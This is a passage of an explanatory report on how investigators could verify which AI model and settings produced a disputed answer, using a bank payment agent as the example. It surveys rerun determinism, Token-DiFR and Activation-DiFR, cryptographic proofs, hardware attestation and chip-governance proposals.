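None of the tests can show whether a clerk had to approve the payment. To check the 14:03 answer itself, an investigator would need data beyond the text, such as the random seed the host used or internal values it saved from the computation.

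## Can an answer be checked afterwards by repeating or proving the computation?

If the host kept the full input and settings of the 14:03 request, an investigator could run the same model again and see whether it orders the same payment. But a second run often gives a different answer even when nothing has changed. Researchers have tried to make runs identical, and have designed checks that tolerate small differences or replace the second run with a mathematical proof.

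### Why a second run differs

A large model performs billions of additions for every token. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

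*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the differences mainly to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches. The rounding in the bank's request therefore depends on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment, which the bank cannot know.

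Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so no tokens were chosen at random. The runs still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The model chooses each token based on the text before it, so a difference like this can make the rest of the answer diverge too.

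Hardware and software add to the problem. Different types of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs these models, can add numbers in different orders, and so can different versions of the serving software. In some models, the other requests in a batch can also affect which parts of the network process a token.

### Making runs identical

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved component.

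vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, now offer modes of this kind. *CoRun* (2026) describes another method, which gave identical tokens and probabilities whether a prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. That test covered three models, but the answers were at most eight tokens long. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them and goes back if it finds a mismatch.

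Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse work saved from an earlier request that began the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the vLLM and SGLang modes under these variations too. vLLM's mode gave identical results every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B.

With Gemma, vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons that varied how the server split up a prompt. Both programs also produced mismatches when the researchers compared an answer generated token by token with the same answer processed in a single pass. In one SGLang configuration, only 3 of 384 such comparisons matched. This matters for audits because verifiers usually process the finished answer in a single pass to save time.

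Qin and colleagues then built their own serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that these variations can't change its results. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and it generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program. The guarantee applies only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. It also doesn't show that the host loaded the right model, since the wrong one can be just as repeatable.

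*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that relies on exact reruns. The customer signs a request that specifies the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling rules and the seed. The host publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, along with a signed receipt containing a hash of each. Anyone can challenge the answer within a fixed period. A group of verifiers then repeats the computation on the same type of GPU, inside secure hardware that keeps the content private. The host loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of the votes confirm that the output is identical.

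A fixed period suits customers who check their answers promptly. In the bank's case, the supplier might not notice the missing payment for months.

### Token-DiFR

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR, a method that doesn't need identical runs. It relies on software generating its "random" choices from the seed. Anyone who has the seed and knows the sampling method can repeat those choices.

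Before the software chooses a token, the model gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. Many serving programs then use Gumbel-Max sampling. They generate a random number for each candidate from the seed, multiply it by the temperature and add it to the logit, then choose the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the program chooses each candidate with exactly the required probability.

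Suppose the bank's model is again copying an account number and gives the right digit a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. Their logits could then be 2.94 and 0. The temperature is 1, and the numbers generated from the seed add 0.20 to the right digit's logit and 3.40 to the wrong digit's. The totals are 3.14 and 3.40, so the agent writes the wrong digit.

Months later, a verifier runs the original input and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in one pass. Because of rounding, the right digit's logit is now 2.95. The seed produces the same random numbers as before, so the totals are 3.15 for the right digit and 3.40 for the wrong one, and the verifier gets the wrong digit too. The investigator now has a good explanation for the error: the claimed model chose the wrong digit when sampling with this seed.

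The verifier checks each token using the host's actual earlier tokens, so one difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, as it would have with the Feynman answers. Processing a finished answer is also often three to five times faster than generating it.

Each token gets a score:

score = verifier's highest total − verifier's total for the token the host reported

If the verifier and the host picked the same token, the score is 0. If the host had reported the right digit in this example, the score would be 3.40 − 3.15 = 0.25. Rounding can cause a small score when two candidates are nearly tied, but it is unlikely to cause a large one. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, about one or two tokens in a thousand from honest setups scored above 0.15, while at least one in a hundred from a 4-bit copy scored above 1. A reported token that the verifier's top-k or top-p setting would have ruled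 out gets the maximum score.

One token is rarely enough to decide, so the verifier averages the scores of many tokens and flags the host if the average is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the verifier runs the model on trusted machines, including every type of GPU it accepts, and measures how much honest runs differ.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In most setups with an honest host, over 98% of the host's tokens matched the verifier's. When the host used a 4-bit copy of the model, 92–93% still matched, so the test needs many tokens to tell the two cases apart.

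AUC is the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered service gets a higher score than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 300 tokens per batch, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999. That figure takes every possible threshold into account. With false alarms limited to 1%, the equivalent figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect on the two smaller models.

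A payment order might have only 30 tokens. With batches of that size, the AUC for a 4-bit copy of the hardest model was 0.87, so one order would be fairly weak evidence. The investigator could include everything else the agent wrote in the same session, but the result would then describe the whole session.

### Different GPUs and different software

Token-DiFR was weakest when the verifier had to accept several types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on A100 and H200 chips differed so much that the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Even with 10,000 tokens, the AUC was 0.77. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test did no better than chance. When the host and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough.

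Switching the serving software from vLLM to Hugging Face's also made about as much difference as 8-bit working memory did on the same model. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face's software out of their main analysis and argue that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. A regulator would have to decide this too.

At temperature zero, the test doesn't need a seed, so anyone can run it on an open model. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's service was close to the 16-bit reference and Silicon Flow's was close to an 8-bit copy, as each company advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

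### Fingerprints of internal values

A model calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce each token. Two copies of a model can produce the same token even though their activations differ, so comparing activations reveals differences that don't appear in the text.

In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the host saves a small fingerprint of the activations as it generates the answer. The host combines thousands of activations into a few numbers, using a random formula that it shares with the verifier. The verifier then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, makes its own fingerprint and measures how far apart the two fingerprints are. This method doesn't need the sampling seed.

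It detected 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens. Detecting 8-bit working memory took less than half a byte of fingerprints per token when the GPUs matched, and 30 bytes for the same accuracy when the host used an A100 and the verifier an H200. A 30-token payment order could therefore be long enough to check by itself, provided the host saved the fingerprints at the time.

But the verifier gets its fingerprint by running finished text through the model, and a host can do the same with text from any source, even a person. A match therefore shows only that the claimed model produces these activations when it processes this text. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as proof that the answer can be reconstructed, not that the model generated it.

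The fingerprint method is still useful against a host that wants to save money by running a cheaper model, because the host would have to run the full model to get the right fingerprints. It protects less against someone changing the recorded answer. Token-DiFR, by contrast, checks the choice of tokens, and text from another source would soon stop fitting the seed's random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods for the most important uses.

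### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The host's software turns the computation into a very large set of equations and produces a file showing that the host has values that satisfy all of them. The verifier can check the file much faster than it could run the model, and producing a valid file for a false result is practically impossible.

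A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A developer could publish a commitment to its model's weights, a value that, like a hash, fixes the weights without disclosing them. A host could then prove that the committed weights produced the answer without revealing them.

Producing the proof is the part that takes the most computation, because the host has to perform cryptographic operations for every elementary step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

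zkLLM, an early system from 2024, took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Each token takes one pass to generate, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would have needed about 23 days of preparation and more than 18 days of proving. Secure hardware is appealing in large part because it takes less time.

### Committing to everything and proving a part

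*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proving a computation by proving only part of it. The method, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides the computation into chunks, where each chunk's output is the next chunk's input. The host first commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. It must then prove the chunks selected by a random challenge, as well as the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the actual prompt and answer.

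The challenge has to come from outside, after the host has committed. Otherwise the host could influence which chunks it has to prove.

Lim and Yong ran the method once on Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, which they set up to handle at most eight tokens of text at a time. They divided the model into 163 chunks, and the host proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. Running the model in the form that the proof requires took 13.5 hours. Committing to all the boundaries and proving the five chunks took another 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46.3 seconds and didn't require the weights. These steps took 13.9 hours in total, after a one-off 5.4 hours to prepare the model.

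Suppose exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong. The chance that the three random choices include it is 3 in 161, or about 1.9%. If the host makes the same change every time, the verifier can keep auditing. The chance that every audit misses the bad chunk is

(158 ÷ 161)^k

where k is the number of independent audits. This is about 50% after 37 audits and just under 5% after 160, so 160 audits give a 95% chance of finding it. At 13.9 hours each, they would take about three months on one such machine.

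A single bad chunk is the hardest to detect. A host that substituted a whole model would probably get most of the chunks wrong. If 80 of the 161 chunks were wrong, one audit would have an 87.5% chance of including at least one of them.

The 14:03 payment happened only once, so 160 audits of other payments would not show what happened in it. But if the host kept all the intermediate values, the regulator could later demand proofs of more chunks, up to all 163. Lim and Yong did not try a full proof on the 70-billion-weight model. On the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama, proving all 47 chunks took about 21 minutes, compared with less than five minutes for seven.

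Proving time depends much more on the size of the model than on the length of the text, so a host can save time by proving several requests together. Proving twelve short requests together on TinyLlama took about 15 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for one alone. But the twelve shared one random selection of chunks, so they count as only one audit.

The proof system works with whole numbers, so Lim and Yong had to convert the model's weights and calculations, and the proof applies only to the converted model. They measured the effect of the conversion on TinyLlama but not on the larger model. The converted and original versions of TinyLlama had the same top choice of token at 84.8–84.9% of 334,705 positions in a standard test text. A proof about the converted model would not show what the original had done, so the host would have to use the converted model from the start to answer the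 bank, and its answers would sometimes differ from the original's.

Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to deploy the method. Their measurements used test parameters that would not be secure in real use, and they don't claim that the proofs are zero-knowledge.

### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues (March 2026) use random checks instead of a full cryptographic proof. The host commits to all the activations in a Merkle tree, the structure that also protects logs. The verifier picks an output value at random, and the host reveals it along with the activations and weights that produced it. The verifier recomputes the value to check it, then picks one of the revealed activations and checks it the same way, continuing back to the original input.

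They compared the method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, using the same computer for the times and zkLLM's published proof size:

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Host's work | 388.3 seconds to prove | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Verifier's work | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |

The method is designed to catch a host that runs a different model. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5% on average. Activations from one version clearly did not fit the other's weights along the paths they tested. They also tried several ways of constructing false activations for the right model, and none passed.

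A host that changes very few values would be harder to catch. If one activation in a layer of 4,096 is false, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. For language models, Anchuri and colleagues leave unsolved the problem of a host that can cheat in any way. The method also reveals some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model might not accept.

They describe a separate procedure for when two hosts give different answers and at least one is honest. A referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds a single step on which the hosts disagree, then checks only that step.

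### What somebody must save at 14:03

All these methods need data that may not exist unless somebody decided in advance to keep it.

| Method | Records from the time of the payment | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Full input, answer, seed, settings, model version, software versions, type of GPU | This setup gives this answer |
| Token-DiFR | Full input, answer, seed, settings, model version | The tokens fit the claimed model, settings and seed, apart from rounding |
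| Activation-DiFR | Full input, answer, model version, fingerprints | The claimed model produces these activations for this text |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Prompt, answer, commitments to all boundaries, and either the proof or the intermediate values | The proved chunks are correct for the converted model |
| Random path | Input, answer, commitment to the activations, and the activations themselves | The values on the chosen path fit the committed weights |

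A rerun requires the full input, including the invoice, not just a hash of it. If the bank and the host both delete the conversation after a month to protect privacy, nobody can repeat the computation, even if they keep the seed and settings for years.

The seed is only a few bytes, but the host has to record it or let the bank choose it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts accept a seed with each request and use a standard sampling method. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference by having a small model draft tokens that the main model then accepts or replaces. To make those answers checkable, the host might also have to record what happened to each drafted token.

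The verifier also needs the weights, or at least a commitment to them. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model. If the model is closed, the developer can use either DiFR method but outsiders can't. In the bank's case, the developer and the host are different companies, so the developer could check the host's work, though it would not be neutral if its own model might be to blame. A developer that hosts its own model would be checking its own work.

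A regulator or an independent laboratory could archive a copy of each version under a confidentiality agreement. Storing hundreds of gigabytes per version would be manageable, but every extra copy would be another target for thieves.

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier could hold only the commitment. But Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies a particular set of weights, not the product name on the bank's contract. If the host itself registers the commitment, someone else has to confirm that it belongs to the model the bank is paying for.

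## What can hardware attest about the model that is running?

Hardware attestation can take milliseconds because the chip only has to sign a statement of what software it has loaded, whereas a cryptographic proof of a single answer can take hours. But attestation requires the regulator to trust the company that made the chip.

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. Chip makers and cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to keep data secret on somebody else's servers. The same isolation could help the bank's regulator, who needs evidence about the host's server that the host did not write.

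### From a key in the chip to a checked report

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, sets out the standard procedure. For the server that handled the 14:03 request, it would work like this:

1. The chip has a secret signing key tied to that particular piece of hardware. The chip maker issues certificates that let others confirm the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the host starts the TEE, the hardware hashes the software that goes into it. These hashes are the "measurements".
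3. The hardware puts the measurements in a report and signs it with the chip's key.
4. A verifier, acting for the bank or the regulator, checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the maker has not revoked them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that the correct software should have. The software's publisher normally supplies them.

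If the host had changed one line of the serving software, the measurement would not match the reference value. Unlike the bank with its own log, the host also can't edit the report and sign it again, because only the hardware can use the key.

Someone could still hide a recent change by presenting an old report. To prevent this, the verifier can send a fresh random number and require the hardware to include it in the signed report. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) uses this method.

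An ordinary signed receipt is much weaker evidence. *AEX* (2026) proposes receipts that link each request to its complete answer, but acknowledges that they don't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt.

### What the report has to cover

The basic measurement covers only what is in memory when the machine starts. The host usually loads a model's weights afterwards because they are so large. Two servers with identical start-up measurements could therefore be running different models.

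Imamura describes a way to include a hash of secret weights in the signed report. The host uses an open-source serving program, so the verifier can read the code and work out the program's correct hash. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the report. The verifier can trust that result without seeing the weights because it has checked the program that calculated it.

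Other files can go into the report too. Linux has a tool that hashes files as programs open them and keeps a list. Separate protected memory stores a running hash of the list, so the operating system can't rewrite it unnoticed. The bank's regulator would need several such additions:

| What the regulator wants to know | How attestation could cover it |
|---|---|
| Weights, including their stored precision | The measured serving program hashes the file as it loads |
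| Serving software and chat template | Start-up measurement, or the list of opened files |
| System prompt | The list of opened files, or a hash signed with each request |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed | A measured settings file, or a hash signed with each request |
| Tools and approval mode | A separate report on the bank's own software |

The last row needs a separate report because the approval switch is in the bank's software, not on the host's machine.

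A hash also identifies a file without describing it. If the weights are secret, the developer has to supply the reference value, and a verifier learns only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running". If the developer publishes a hash for each model version, the regulator can at least match the report to a version name.

To tell the verifier more, Imamura proposes testing the secret file inside a TEE and issuing a certificate that links the file's hash to the test results. A regulator could learn, for example, how the model with that hash scored on a security test. The developer could still run many tests and show only the good results, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify the tests they require. The prototype checked a Python script, not a language model.

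### A certificate for one answer

A report on a machine shows what the machine had loaded, but not whether it handled a particular request. During Anthropic's routing error in 2025, each server that received misrouted requests could have produced an accurate report of what it had loaded.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, address this with "input-model-output attestation". A program inside the TEE runs the model, hashes the model, the input and the output, and has the hardware sign all three hashes together:

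certificate = signature(hash of model, hash of input, hash of output)

If the bank kept the agent's full input and its payment order, the regulator could hash them and compare the hashes with the certificate. The host couldn't later claim the model had given a different answer, or that the answer belonged to another request. The design assumes a dishonest provider may control everything on the machine, including the operating system, except the TEE.

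Duddu and colleagues tested this on six small models, the largest with 14.7 million weights. Producing the hardware signature took 23 to 32 milliseconds. Because the models were so small, the total overhead was large, ranging from 40% to almost 4,000% of the time for one inference. For a language model that takes several seconds to answer, the same signature would add about 1% or less.

They also measured a method in which the program creates its own signing key inside the TEE, has the hardware attest that key once, and then uses it to sign each answer. This reduced the overhead to between 17% and 117%.

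Larger models take longer to hash. The largest test model, at 59 megabytes, took about a tenth of a second. At that rate, an 810-gigabyte model would take about 22 minutes, so a host could not rehash it for every request. *KNOX* (2026), a system for AI agents, hashes the weights once per run and then hashes each input and output. Its certificate also includes an attestation from the GPU, so that nobody can swap the model unnoticed.

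*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds the system prompt to the signed data. This would help the bank's regulator if the host had added its own standing instructions. The certificate contains hashes of the private inputs, so someone can check the certificate without reading the inputs.

*KNOX* also covers part of the question about autonomy. It produces an attestation that the system checked a proposed action against every applicable rule, and that the tool ran only if the action passed them all. This could show that the software enforced a limit on payments, but not that a clerk read the invoice before approving a payment.

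None of this shows the regulator why the model chose the wrong account. The certificate links the answer to an attested setup, but a second run might give a different answer, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* acknowledges. In the paper's experiment, software imitated a security chip and a label stood in for a real model file, so the experiment tested the procedure but not the security of any hardware.

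The certificate in *Laminator* also doesn't include the time. The bank would need a timestamp from an outside service to show that the agent produced this order at 14:03.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined certificates for individual answers with certified safety tests. Their design is for a developer that won't share its weights and an auditor that won't share its test questions. It has three steps:

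1. If necessary, the developer makes a smaller, quantized copy of the model inside a TEE. A certificate links the hash of the copy to the hash of the original.
2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the tests. It publishes a certificate in a public log, linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. A user sends an encrypted prompt to a TEE running the model. The answer comes back with a certificate that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

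In the third step, the TEE checks the model's hash against the published certificates before accepting any prompts, and stops if they don't match. The check would also catch an honest mistake, such as loading the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such certificates in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit.

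A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. Nitro Enclaves had no GPU, so the baselines were the same quantized model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit copy on a GPU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
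| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. Most of the difference from the GPU therefore came from using an ordinary processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. A 30-token payment order would have taken about 16 seconds in the enclave, compared with 0.15 seconds on the GPU.

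Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Duddu and colleagues are more optimistic, citing work that found comparable performance on such GPUs. Neither team measured this itself.

The prototype also shows why customers need to keep their own certificates. Each session runs in a fresh enclave with no permanent storage, so that one user's prompts can't leak to the next. If the bank had used this system and thrown away its certificate, the regulator could not get another from the enclave, which keeps no copy of the conversation after the session ends.

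### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA, whose GPUs run many of the largest models, has supported confidential computing since the H100. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt data travelling between the GPU and the rest of the computer. This encryption is enough for a model that fits on one GPU.

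A model with 405 billion weights needs many H100s, which constantly exchange data over separate, faster connections. O'Gara and colleagues thought those connections would probably need encryption hardware too, and that later chips might include it. Imamura lists three generations of NVIDIA chips that support TEEs: Hopper, which includes the H100, and its successors Blackwell and Rubin.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

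Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer. Its main purpose is privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that the company's engineers have no special access that would let them bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. They also must not be able to gain such access by loading extra software onto a running server.

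Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment to publish the software image of every version it puts into service and list each image in an append-only log. A user's device will send data only to a server that can attest that it is running software listed in that log. Outside researchers can inspect the same images.

The device checks the server before sending anything, so unlisted software should never receive the request. The bank could similarly have its agent refuse to send an invoice to a server without a valid report. The bank would also have to save the report for the check to be useful to a regulator months later.

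Apple announced in June 2026 that it was expanding the system beyond its own data centres. This makes attestation more important, because Apple no longer controls all the buildings that house the servers.

### Who offers attested inference?

Ansari's September 2026 survey rates how close each mechanism is to commercial use. "Near-term" means that the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up. "Requires R&D" means that important parts are missing and could take five to ten years to develop. The survey also counts how many of the relevant kinds of adversary each mechanism could handle.

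| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate against | Partly adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Signed tool calls | Currently deployable | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The rating for signed tool calls applies to the signatures that Anthropic and Google already attach to some outputs. Only the provider can check these signatures, and a version that outsiders could verify would need further work. A second person, who independently rated seven of the survey's mechanisms, rated signed tool calls one step lower.

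None of the four large providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) offered attested inference through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests. Google and AWS rented out machines with TEEs, and NVIDIA's technology was available, but customers who called a model through an API could not get a report on the machine that answered. Ansari concludes that the obstacle was the companies' product decisions, not missing technology.

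That finding rests on documentation from 22 May 2026. Smaller companies do offer the service. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use TEEs to distinguish themselves from competitors. Customers can check a server's report before sending a prompt. Public logs can preserve the reports and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. This is close to what the bank's regulator needs, if the reports cover the weights as well as the code.

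Larger companies are also moving in this direction. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that in September the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to a service that gives each customer a separate system. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on the subject.

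The company OPAQUE's open standard for restricting model weights to approved hardware, published in September, is further from practical use. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

Most of these companies sell privacy. Even if the service keeps no logs, the bank could prove what the model answered by keeping the exchange and a certificate for that answer, but a report on the machine alone would not be enough.

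### Proposals to build governance into chips

Some researchers want AI chips to routinely produce evidence for regulators. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could sign measurements of the work they do, prove how many other chips they are connected to, report their location, or stop working without a valid licence.

Only signed measurements directly concern what a chip was running. The simplest version counts how much computation the chip performed. A more detailed version could confirm facts about the workload, such as that a developer ran certain safety evaluations, without revealing the model. The paper is mainly about training, where regulators want to know how much computing power a developer used.

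Petrie and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes this as a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a second processor that verifies how the chip is used and enforces rules. The rules could change over time, and the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could set them. To protect trade secrets, the processor could report only a general conclusion, such as that a training run had stayed below a set amount of computation.

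*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms. It points out that FlexHEG's single guarantee processor would be easier to protect than thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, but would also be a single point of failure. At the time, nobody had published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through that processor.

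NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter computation. But the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator. The survey rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development.

Even a perfect meter could not show the bank's regulator which version of a model ran, because two versions of the same model perform almost exactly the same number of operations per token. The meter would need to be combined with a hash of the weights.

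The chips would also take a long time to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough. On that estimate, a programme that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every important manufacturer to take part.

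Ansari argues that governance hardware only has to make tampering evident, not prevent it entirely, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. That is more realistic, but somebody still has to inspect the hardware or notice that its reports have stopped.

### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes this objection and adds that attestation works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A host that spreads requests across several types of chip may therefore be able to attest only some of its answers.

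The chip maker usually has much less reason than the bank or the host to lie about a misdirected payment. But the chip maker and the host are sometimes the same company. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, AWS supplied both the attestation technology and the cloud service. If AWS also hosted the bank's model, the regulator would still be relying on the host.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This strengthens the evidence but makes it harder to keep the model secret, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose it. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the dependence on chip makers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a new system for producing such proofs. According to *FlashProve-Next*, however, proving an answer with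 FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to process the prompt.

Researchers have shown that physical access to a machine can defeat some current products. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party run the machines that issue certificates, and suggests cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres. This works if the dispute is between a developer and its customer, but in the bank's case the cloud company is the host, so it has an interest in the outcome.

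Flaws discovered later are a particular problem for old records. When a chip maker learns of a serious vulnerability, it can revoke the affected version, and certificates issued under that version then fail verification. A developer can repeat a safety test on repaired hardware and get a new certificate, but nobody can repeat the 14:03 payment, so the regulator would have to decide whether to believe a certificate from before the repair. The regulator would also need an outside time stamp to know that the certificate was that old.

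Attestation also doesn't guarantee that a service is secure in other ways. Miller describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. The marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers after the test revealed a breach or misuse, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. One case is weak evidence about the technology in general, but a valid report on one machine doesn't show that every other system handling a request is secure.

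### Older chips, privacy and cost

Chips without these features will stay in use for years. Gomes replies that governments also phased out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals gradually, by setting stricter standards for new production. The share of computing power outside the system would fall as companies replaced their equipment. This is a reasonable answer for a policy that aims to cover most computing, but it doesn't help a regulator investigating an incident that involved an older chip.

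The system would also depend on a few companies, above all NVIDIA for design and TSMC for manufacturing. Gomes thinks they might prefer one international standard to different rules in each country, but says it is unclear whether they would cooperate voluntarily. In systems with no internet connection, such as some military ones, chips could check their licences locally and renew them periodically, with inspections where necessary.

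O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed reporting hardware to monitor citizens or suppress lawful activity, and that companies would worry about their trade secrets. Reporting only hashes and general conclusions reduces these risks. A certificate for the bank's payment, for example, could identify the model without revealing the supplier or the amount. Location reports and compulsory licences are more intrusive, and a regulator who only wants to know which model ran doesn't need either.

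The work involved depends on how much new hardware a proposal requires. FlexHEG would need new chip designs and years of testing. A host that already has GPUs with confidential computing would mainly need to adapt its serving software and publish reference values. It would have to publish new values with every update, because even a small code fix changes the measurement. For a company that updates its software several times a week, updating these values could be more work than producing the signatures.

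## Which lessons from truck recorders carry over to AI?

A signed report from a chip, like a tachograph record, lets an inspector check what a company did without relying on the company's word. The table compares the two truck recorders with attested AI inference as a few companies now sell it.

| | EU tachograph | US electronic logging device | AI attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the recorder | An authority approves each model; approved workshops install and inspect it | The vendor certifies its own product; FMCSA has vetted applications since December 2025 | No public authority; the chip maker vouches for the chip, and the software's publisher supplies the correct hashes |
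| Who holds the keys | The devices and smartcards; national authorities issue the cards | The vendor's software produces each log file and its authentication value | The chip, under certificates from its maker |
| Second independent source | Satellite positions, toll records, number-plate cameras | Receipts, dispatch and payroll records, which the carrier keeps | None required; researchers propose power sensors and network taps |
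| Who inspects, and where | Police and inspectors, at the roadside and at company premises | Inspectors at the roadside; FMCSA at carriers' offices | Customers or their auditors, remotely |
| Missing records | An offence, but in Italy a cheaper one than the records might have revealed | The carrier must assign or explain any trip without a driver | The AI Act does not require attestation; a customer's software can refuse a server that has no valid report |
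| Who gains from a false record | Haulier and driver | Carrier, driver and sometimes vendor | Host, deployer or developer, depending on the dispute |
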